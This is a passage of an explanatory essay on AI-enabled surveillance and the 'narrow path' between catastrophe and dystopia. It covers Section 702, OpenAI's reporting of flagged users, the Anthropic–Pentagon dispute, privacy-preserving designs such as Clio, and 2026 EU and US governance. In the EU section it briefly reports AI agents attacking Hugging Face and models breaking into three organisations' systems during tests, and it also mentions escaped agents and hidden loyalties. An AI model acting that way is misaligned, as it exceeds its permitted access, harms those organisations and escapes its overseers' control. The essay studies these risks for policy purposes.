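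This evidence supports the fear that citizens would find bad rulers harder to remove if those rulers inherited a surveillance system. It does not show that surveillance turns democracies into dictatorships, because it comes from a state whose citizens already could not vote out their government.

### What people stop reading

Surveillance can also change people's behaviour even when no one is arrested. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was collecting data from large internet companies. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) examined 81 million views of 48 English Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks, from January 2012 to August 2014. Views dropped by almost 30% immediately after the disclosures, or by just under 20% excluding the article on Hamas, whose readership soared during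 two conflicts in Gaza. Monthly views of the remaining articles had been growing by about 30,000 a month before the disclosures and fell by about 33,000 a month afterwards.

Penney compared the most sensitive articles with 25 articles about security agencies, which people had less reason to fear reading. Views of the sensitive articles fell by more than a quarter, while views of the others hardly changed.

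The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) points out that the study counted only desktop views, at a time when readers were moving to phones. This shift probably does not explain the result, since it should have affected both groups of articles. A more serious problem is that the Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013 may have drawn extra readers to articles about terrorism just before Snowden's disclosures, which would make the later fall look larger. An earlier study of Google searches for sensitive terms found a fall of only 5%.

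So the size of the effect is very uncertain. But reading an encyclopedia is legal, and Penney found little evidence that the government punished anyone for it. Even a modest fall in reading therefore suggests that people gave up some freedom because they thought somebody might be watching. This damages public debate, though it is far from dystopia.

### Twenty years of arguments over one American law

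Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, added in 2008, is a good test of whether a democracy can limit surveillance once it has begun. It lets intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each person. When those foreigners write to Americans, the agencies also collect the Americans' messages, and the FBI can search for them without a warrant.

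The programme is clearly useful to the government. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that it covers hundreds of thousands of foreigners a year and that, according to the government, more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it. *Why Congress is fighting over a central tool of American surveillance* (NEPM, 2026) quotes a former National Security Agency lawyer who said the government credits the programme with helping to disrupt several terrorist attacks.

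It has also produced serious abuses. In 2023 the government released a court opinion describing more than 278,000 improper FBI searches over several years. The FBI had searched for information about people arrested at racial justice protests, suspects in the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, and 19,000 donors to a congressional candidate.

The FBI then tightened its rules, and in 2024 Congress required more approvals and banned searches meant only to find evidence of ordinary crimes. According to official figures, FBI searches for Americans fell from about 3 million in 2021, many of them from a single investigation into a cyberattack, to 119,000 in 2022 and 5,518 in 2024. But the 2024 law also widened the range of companies that must help the government, and a proposal to require warrants failed in the House on a tied vote.

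The official count may be too low because the Justice Department discovered that FBI staff had used a filtering tool that searched the data without recording each search. *Congress Should Be in No Rush To Renew FISA's Section 702* (Tuccille, 2026) reports a "dramatic spike" in 2025 in sensitive searches, which involve journalists and political or religious organizations. The FBI has acknowledged holding 39,650 pages that may concern its failures to follow the rules, but by June 2026 it had released none to the think tank suing for them. The status of the independent board that oversees such programmes was uncertain because President Trump had dismissed its Democratic members.

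The programme's purpose has widened too. Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Divided Over Renewal of U.S. Surveillance Program as Deadline Nears* (2026) quotes privacy advocates who say agencies now use what began as a counterterrorism power against drugs and cyberattacks, and for domestic surveillance.

Congress has always given Section 702 an expiry date, so the government must defend it every few years. After a short extension in April 2026, the House rejected another by 218 votes to 198, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *FISA Section 702 Lapsed on Friday* (2026). The law lapsed on 12 June. In *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves*, Shutt calls this the first missed deadline in nearly two decades and reports that negotiations had stopped over Trump's choice of a temporary intelligence director. The law still allows collection to continue until the court's existing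 approval runs out in March 2027.

Courts, journalists and legislators have exposed surveillance abuses and got the rules changed, which counts against the strongest version of premise 4. This kind of correction depends heavily on outsiders being able to check the agencies' claims.

### Similar weaknesses in democracies and autocracies

In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six AI systems used in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. They found that many of the features that enable authoritarian practices appeared in both democracies and autocracies, although they had expected clear differences between political systems.

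Moscow's metro introduced face recognition as a convenient way to pay. By 2022, police had reportedly used it to identify and detain 141 residents for taking part in protests. The American company Flock Safety runs licence-plate cameras in more than 6,000 cities. Police have to record why they search its data, but investigators found entries too vague to audit properly. In Israel, analysts were supposed to verify the military targets proposed by a system called Lavender. According to press investigations, they sometimes spent only 20 seconds checking that a target was male.

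Only the Dutch system clearly ended because of outside scrutiny. Amsterdam tested software for detecting welfare fraud, found in a series of audits that it was biased, and abandoned it.

Sania and colleagues chose systems that already raised concerns and left the features that might prevent abuse for later research. Their six cases therefore cannot establish how often democratic safeguards fail, but they do show that elections do not guarantee that anyone enforces the rules, and that a system built for one purpose can later be used for another.

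### When AI companies tell the police

AI developers already monitor their customers. OpenAI said in August 2025 that its software looks for users who seem to be planning to harm others and sends their conversations to a small team of reviewers, who can ban an account and may tell the police if they see an imminent threat of serious physical harm. OpenAI said it was not reporting users at risk of suicide, out of respect for their privacy. American law also requires online companies to report child sexual abuse material when they find it.

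On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, most of them at a secondary school. The Wall Street Journal reported later that month that OpenAI's software had flagged the killer's ChatGPT account in June 2025 because of conversations about gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed the account, and some wanted to tell the police. OpenAI confirmed banning the account but said it had not reported it because it had found no sign of credible or imminent planning. The killer later opened a second account.

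In a letter to the Canadian government, OpenAI said it had made its rules more flexible, so that its reviewers could now report a user who seemed dangerous even if the conversation did not reveal a target, a method and a time. The company also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. It said it would have reported the account under the new rules.

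The monitoring software had worked in this case, and the failure came from a human decision about when to act. Lowering the threshold for reporting users would also send the police to more people who were writing fiction, venting anger or asking about the news, and a private company makes these decisions without a judge.

### A thousand innocent people for each plotter

Suppose one person in a million is planning mass murder, and software flags 99% of plotters and only 0.1% of everyone else. Among a million people, it will almost certainly flag the one plotter, along with about 1,000 innocent people. So a flagged person has only about a one in 1,000 chance of being a plotter, even though the software sounds extremely accurate.

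In October 2025 OpenAI said that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. If these rates applied to them, the software would flag 792 of 800 plotters and about 800,000 innocent people. Suppose human reviewers then cleared 99% of the innocent people and wrongly cleared 1% of the plotters. They would report about 784 plotters and 8,000 innocent people to the police, or roughly ten innocent people for each plotter. They would also have read the private conversations of the 792,000 innocent people they cleared.

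Ten visits from a polite officer might be acceptable if they helped catch a mass murderer, but ten arrests would be much harder to defend. The system would still have missed 16 plotters, which is too many if any one of them could release a disease that kills billions. Nobody can measure the 99% figure well, because so few mass murderers have left conversations on which to test the software.

### Anthropic and the US defence department

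A government could also use AI to analyse data that it already has or can buy. In early 2026 this led to a public dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which had a contract to use the company's Claude models. The department wanted to use them for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a statement on 26 February that the law had not kept up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine these scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. The department replied that it had no interest in illegal mass surveillance and that a supplier should not decide how the military uses its tools.

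The next day Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would label the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement with the department. After criticism, it added wording to the agreement that its systems would not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of Americans. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures against it. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation under a different law.

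The dispute shows that a developer can refuse to help with surveillance, at least for a while and with considerable losses. Such refusals could also help prevent an AI-enabled coup. But a government that can change suppliers only has to find one that will agree. The department also reasonably argued that voters did not choose Anthropic to set military policy. A law against buying such data without a warrant would be more democratic than a contract clause, and would bind every supplier.

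### Learning one fact without seeing the rest

Some researchers think better technology could make surveillance less intrusive. In *The Case for Privacy Optimism* (2020), Ben Garfinkel distinguishes between privacy from the people around us and privacy from institutions. Modern technology has often improved the first while damaging the second. A person can now look up an embarrassing illness without asking a neighbour, but a search company may keep a record. Garfinkel hopes AI can help protect privacy from institutions, because software can look for a specific danger without showing a human everything else. A bomb-sniffing dog similarly lets a guard learn whether a suitcase contains explosives without seeing what else is inside.

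Andrew Trask and colleagues, including Garfinkel, developed the idea in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020). They argue that people often share too much because they cannot reveal one fact without revealing others, or control what the recipient does with a copy. Their framework has five goals:

- Input privacy lets someone analyse information without seeing it.
- Output privacy stops the recipient from working out more than the answer was supposed to reveal.
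- Input verification checks that the information is genuine.
- Output verification checks that the computer did the agreed calculation.
- Flow governance ensures that nobody can change the agreed use of the information alone.

Secret sharing, a method from cryptography, can help with the last goal. Suppose street cameras encrypt their recordings, and opening a recording requires two of three bodies to agree: the police, a court and an independent ombudsman. The key is a number, say 40. The system secretly chooses another number, say 7, and draws the line y = 40 + 7x. It gives the police the line's value at x = 1 (47), the court the value at x = 2 (54) and the ombudsman the value at x = 3 (61), then deletes the key.

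The police cannot find the key alone, because a line through their point could have any starting value. If the court agrees to help, the police can use the two points to work out that the line rises by 7 at each step, so its starting value, the key, is 40. Real systems use enormous numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a single share reveals nothing about the key. If each camera used a new key every hour, approval to open one recording would not give the police access to the rest.

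Anthropic's Clio, described in December 2024, puts a related approach into practice. An AI model summarizes each conversation, leaving out private details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model writes a general description of each group. Clio discards groups with too few users and checks the descriptions for anything that could still identify someone. Staff can then see what people use Claude for without reading their conversations. In a test on artificial conversations with known topics, Clio reconstructed the distribution of topics with 94% accuracy.

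Clio also uncovered a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines, although each conversation looked harmless by itself. Anthropic removed the accounts, so authorized staff must have been able to trace a suspicious group of conversations back to its users. Users' privacy therefore depends on rules about access as well as on the software.

This privacy protection also makes Clio poorly suited to finding a lone terrorist, since it is designed to hide one person's unusual conversations. Conversations also can't be screened the way DNA is, against a list of dangerous sequences, because nobody has a list of sentences that only a mass murderer would write.

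### Rulers who remove the limits

The main objection to all these designs is that technical limits work only as long as those in power keep them in place. A government can order engineers to change the software, or replace the people who hold the keys. Suppose each of the three keyholders has a 5% chance of becoming corrupt. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least two become corrupt is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%. If one president can appoint all three, that probability may be close to 5%. The dismissals from the American oversight board show that this is a practical concern.

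Defenders can reply that ordinary laws have the same weakness, and that technical limits at least make abuse slower and easier to notice. If a president has to replace a judge and an ombudsman before opening the recordings, journalists, courts and voters have time to react. This works only if they can still resist, and it may fail after an attack, when frightened voters want the limits removed.

The best protection against a future government is to store less data for it to inherit. If cameras delete their recordings after a week, a new ruler can search only a week of his opponents' past movements, even if he changes the software. He can still begin recording everyone from that day on, so deletion mainly protects what people did before he took power.

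## Is the narrow path a policy that governments can act on?

A legislature can order the police to delete camera recordings after a week, and a court can check whether they did. It is much less clear how a government would obey an instruction to stay on the narrow path. A policy that a government can act on should name who has to act, specify what they have to do, show when a country is straying towards catastrophe or dystopia, and give people a reason to comply.

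### Four tests

Suleyman and Bhaskar make clear who would carry out some of their ten steps. Governments would license developers, and companies that sell access to models would check their customers. But nobody in particular is responsible for changing the culture of research, and some state would have to found the AI Audit Authority before it could act.

The steps also vary in how specific they are. An official could fairly quickly draft a law based on the proposal to screen all DNA orders. An "Apollo programme" for safety is much harder to draft, because someone would have to decide its budget and what counts as success.

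The path does worst on the third test. Business Monthly's *Mustafa Suleyman’s The Next Wave Explores How To Contain AI* (2025) quotes the book's warnings that "complete openness" would push humanity off the path and that "overreach on control is a fast track to dystopia". These warnings describe the extremes, but every government is somewhere in between and needs to know which extreme it is moving toward.

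A government could publish a few figures every year. To track the risk of catastrophe, it could report how often biology graduates using AI complete dangerous laboratory tasks, and how many hospitals have installed important software updates. To track the risk of dystopia, it could report how many people's private conversations officials read, how many of those people were innocent, and how often courts refused surveillance requests. These figures don't measure either risk directly, but a sharp rise in the number of innocent people under investigation would be a good reason to loosen the controls.

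Incentives are strongest where a state can take something away, such as a licence. They are weak for the voluntary steps, given the commercial pressures the book describes. Governments need incentives too, because few rulers limit their own powers unless voters or courts make them.

### What the critics say

Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs, in Issues in Science and Technology's *AI's Wave*, find something "deeply naive and unrealistic" about many of the book's proposals. They cite the economist Richard Nelson's distinction between putting a man on the moon and raising people out of poverty. A moon landing is a daunting engineering problem, but everyone can agree on whether it has succeeded, whereas people disagree about what causes poverty and who should pay to end it. Mitcham and Fuchs think that even if the money were available, an international AI safety programme would be more like ending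 poverty.

This is fair about the programme as a whole, but less fair about its parts. Engineers can work on isolating a dangerous system much as they worked on rockets, but deciding who may use an off switch is a political problem that engineering won't solve.

Mitcham and Fuchs also ask whether any nation or international body could detect and prevent dangerous AI development everywhere. They suspect Suleyman of "pessimism aversion", his own term for the habit of avoiding bleak conclusions. Brad Worley, a US Air Force captain who reviewed the book for Air University, calls most if not all of the steps "grandiose and largely unattainable" because of the bureaucracy and cost involved. He thinks Suleyman undermines his appeal by first showing how earlier attempts at containment, such as the Ottoman Empire's restrictions on printing, failed.

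Some of the best evidence for the critics comes from the book. In passages that Business Monthly quotes, Suleyman and Bhaskar describe governments struggling with declining trust, entrenched inequality and polarized politics. Laws take years to pass, while the technology changes every week. Yet the sixth step relies on these same governments, and their polarized legislatures would have to fund it.

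### A direction for many separate measures

Defenders can reply that the narrow path is a direction for policy rather than a single law. Suleyman and Bhaskar complain of hundreds of scattered programmes and call for "a banner imperative" to join them. Under such an imperative, an official drafting a rule on DNA screening would also ask who could see the records of honest customers, and one drafting a privacy law would ask whether a company could still report a planned attack.

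The critics accept part of this. Worley thinks the steps are a good starting point for discussion, and Mitcham and Fuchs grant that recent European and American efforts to regulate AI can be read as attempts at the sixth and seventh steps.

A broad aim guided many specific measures in Swedish road safety. In 1997 parliament adopted the goal that nobody should die or be seriously injured on the roads. Engineers and town councils used it to justify crash barriers, roundabouts and lower speed limits. Yearly deaths have since fallen by more than half, though safer cars also helped. But Sweden could use its death counts to see which roads needed work. A government trying to avoid an engineered pandemic or a permanent tyranny cannot wait for one to happen before judging its policies, so it depends on indirect figures like the ones above.

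### The path as a range of control

If a government could measure the risks of catastrophe and dystopia, the narrow path would be the range between the weakest control that keeps the risk of catastrophe tolerable and the strongest control that keeps the risk of dystopia tolerable. If the first level of control is higher than the second, there is no path.

The earlier example of independent controls that each stop 70% of attempts can show how this works. All the numbers are invented. Suppose people make A attempts a year that would cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped them, and resilience stops a share d of the attempts that get past the controls. With n controls, the expected number of catastrophes per year is A × (1 − d) × 0.3ⁿ. Suppose each control also adds k to the yearly chance of a lasting tyranny, for a total of k × n. If people will tolerate up to 0.1% a year of each, the number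 of controls has to satisfy

ln(A(1 − d) / 0.001) / ln(1 / 0.3) ≤ n ≤ 0.001 / k.

With one attempt every ten years, no resilience and k = 0.02%, the left side is about 3.8 and the right side is 5, so the government can use four or five controls. The table shows what happens as attacks get cheaper and attempts become more common.

| Situation | Fewest controls needed | Most controls tolerable | Path |
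|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt in ten years | 4 | 5 | Four or five controls |
| Three attempts in ten years | 5 | 5 | Exactly five |
| One attempt a year | 6 | 5 | Empty |
| One a year, but resilience stops 70% of what gets through | 5 | 5 | Exactly five |
| One a year, but oversight halves the risk of tyranny from each control | 6 | 10 | Six to ten |
| One a year, with both the resilience and the oversight | 5 | 10 | Five to ten |

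When attacks take fewer resources, the minimum level of control needed to keep their risk acceptable rises, and the path narrows. Better defence lowers that minimum, and accountable oversight raises the maximum level of control that is acceptable. If the minimum exceeds the maximum, a government has to improve defence or oversight, slow the technology, or accept more of one risk than it considers tolerable.

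If the controls are independent, ten times as many attempts require only about two more controls, which is encouraging. But if each extra control stopped only half of the attempts that reached it, the same increase would require three or four more.

People who agree on the facts can also disagree about whether a path exists, because they have different values. Someone who would tolerate only half as much risk of tyranny could accept at most two controls without better oversight. For that person, no path exists in any row except the last, where exactly five controls would work. Nobody knows A or k even to within a factor of ten, so nobody can say which row is closest to the truth.

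### Walking the path forever

If people must walk the path forever, as Suleyman and Bhaskar claim, even a small yearly risk of leaving it matters. At the 1% yearly risk used earlier, the chance of still being on the path is about 37% after a century and less than 1% after 500 years.

The limits in the example are much stricter, but any constant risk, however small, makes failure almost certain in the end. If both risks were at the maximum of 0.1% a year, the chance of avoiding both would be about 82% over a century and 14% over a thousand years.

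The long-run outlook is much better if the risk keeps falling. If a yearly risk of 1% falls by 5% of its value every year, all the future yearly risks add up to only 20%, and the chance of never failing is about 82%. If the risk falls by 2% a year instead, that chance is about 61%. A government that wants to avoid failure indefinitely should therefore prefer measures whose benefits accumulate. Installing air filters in more buildings each year keeps reducing the danger, while a patrol takes the same effort every year just to hold the risk steady.

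Missteps are also less dangerous if a country can correct them. Expiry dates like the one on Section 702 help, because a legislature can end a mistaken policy by doing nothing.

### What governments had by December 2026

Governments and companies took several steps in 2026 that resemble parts of the narrow path. Most of them aim at catastrophe.

| Measure | Binding? | Main danger addressed | Limits on the controllers |
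|---|---|---|---|
| EU powers over advanced models | Yes | Catastrophe | Companies can go to court |
| EU bans on social scoring and some biometric uses | Yes, with exceptions | Dystopia | The bans also cover public authorities |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes, as state law | Catastrophe | Audits check companies, not the state |
| White House accord | No | Catastrophe | Auditors and board committees check companies |
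| Embedded evaluators and pacing | No | Catastrophe | Outsiders check companies |
| US–China dialogue | No | Accidents and war | None |

#### The European Union

The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of the most advanced models, examine the models and their source code, and require safety measures. Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, that would be more than €9 billion. The Commission can also make a company's safety promises legally binding.

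*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the European Commission can order a developer to withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases, and that a spokesman publicly raised this possibility in September. But *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (European Commission) describes talks with developers as the "first tool of choice".

The first serious test came in October, when the AI Office sent formal questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models had gained access to the systems of three organizations during tests. Both companies had already volunteered documents, which the Office considered insufficient. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, Anthropic had found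 its three cases by reviewing more than 140,000 test runs.

It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers these incidents. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, and some lawyers think this exemption covers the incidents. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who said the rules do not apply during testing but do apply if a model escapes and affects the European market. By mid-October the Commission had not found any breach or imposed a penalty.

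The dispute exposes a gap in the controls. The Commission's most severe power is to take a model off the market, which does little about a dangerous model that a company is still testing. A recall also cannot retrieve open weights that people have already downloaded. The Office may also lack the staff to use its other powers well. Christoph calls the unit that oversees the riskiest models small, and cites a recommendation to expand it to at least 160 people by 2030. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that campaign groups were still urging EU leaders in late November to enforce the law fully.

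The same law also addresses dystopia. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists practices that have been illegal, with some exceptions, since February 2025. They include social scoring, collecting facial images indiscriminately, and using AI to read emotions at work or school. The maximum fine is 7% of turnover, more than twice the maximum for breaking the rules on advanced models.

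But the law does not apply to AI used only for national security, and the EU has postponed many of its other protections. Detailed rules for high-risk AI in policing, migration and biometric identification will now apply from December 2027. The Commission therefore gained its powers over AI developers more than a year before many of the limits on police take effect.

#### The United States

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

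The accord is a single page. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes its four layers of oversight. Companies monitor their models during training and use, an internal team checks the monitoring, an external auditor checks the team's work, and an independent committee of the board makes sure the problems get fixed. The accord has no formal enforcement, although President Trump called it "morally binding".

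It has since become more specific. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials and the companies agreed on dates on 3 December. By 31 December the companies are to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards and aim to hold a first board review.

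The accord now does fairly well on the first two tests, because it names six companies and gives them tasks with deadlines. Its incentives are much weaker, because a company can leave without legal penalty and chooses and pays its own auditor. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, so the accord does not cover Suleyman's employer Microsoft or the Chinese companies that publish most of the leading open models.

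The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive practices, could add some pressure. It is investigating several leading AI companies, and a company that publicly promised audits but did not carry them out might have to answer for deceiving customers. A new federal task force is also considering how existing liability laws apply to AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the task force will report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation on 4 October.

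Illinois has gone further by legally requiring audits under SB 315. Developers covered by the law can't opt out as they could with a voluntary promise, but one state has far less influence than the federal government over where companies train their models and how they test them.

Some companies have proposed going beyond audits. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for outside evaluators permanently based inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of development, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to hosting such evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Evaluators who work in the building every day could notice a dangerous experiment much earlier than a yearly auditor. They might also discover a hidden loyalty in a model, which would help prevent a coup by the company's executives.

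Coordinating the pace voluntarily is harder to defend. If the leading companies agree to slow down together, they may prevent an accident, but they may also protect themselves from competition. According to Baker Botts, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has warned that companies could use safety concerns to lobby for rules that give them an anti-competitive "moat". A public authority could set the pace instead, subject to court review, but that would require the kind of law the White House has so far avoided.

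#### The United States and China

In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one says "super intelligence" where the Chinese one says "AI". In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

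After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. He did not expect this to affect the competition between the two countries (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

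An incident channel could be very useful if an AI agent escaped and one government mistook its attack for one by the other government. The agreement to keep a human involved in military decisions is harder to check. A commander may approve a plan in a few seconds without understanding it, and a rival has no obvious way of finding out. The rule also wouldn't stop a leader from using obedient AI against his own citizens, because the leader is the human involved.

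Most of these measures add controls, but few reduce the risk that each control leads to tyranny. Governments could do more to reduce this risk without waiting for a treaty. For example, a law that gave inspectors access to AI companies could expire after three years, forbid the inspectors to keep users' conversations, and require them to publish every request a court refused.
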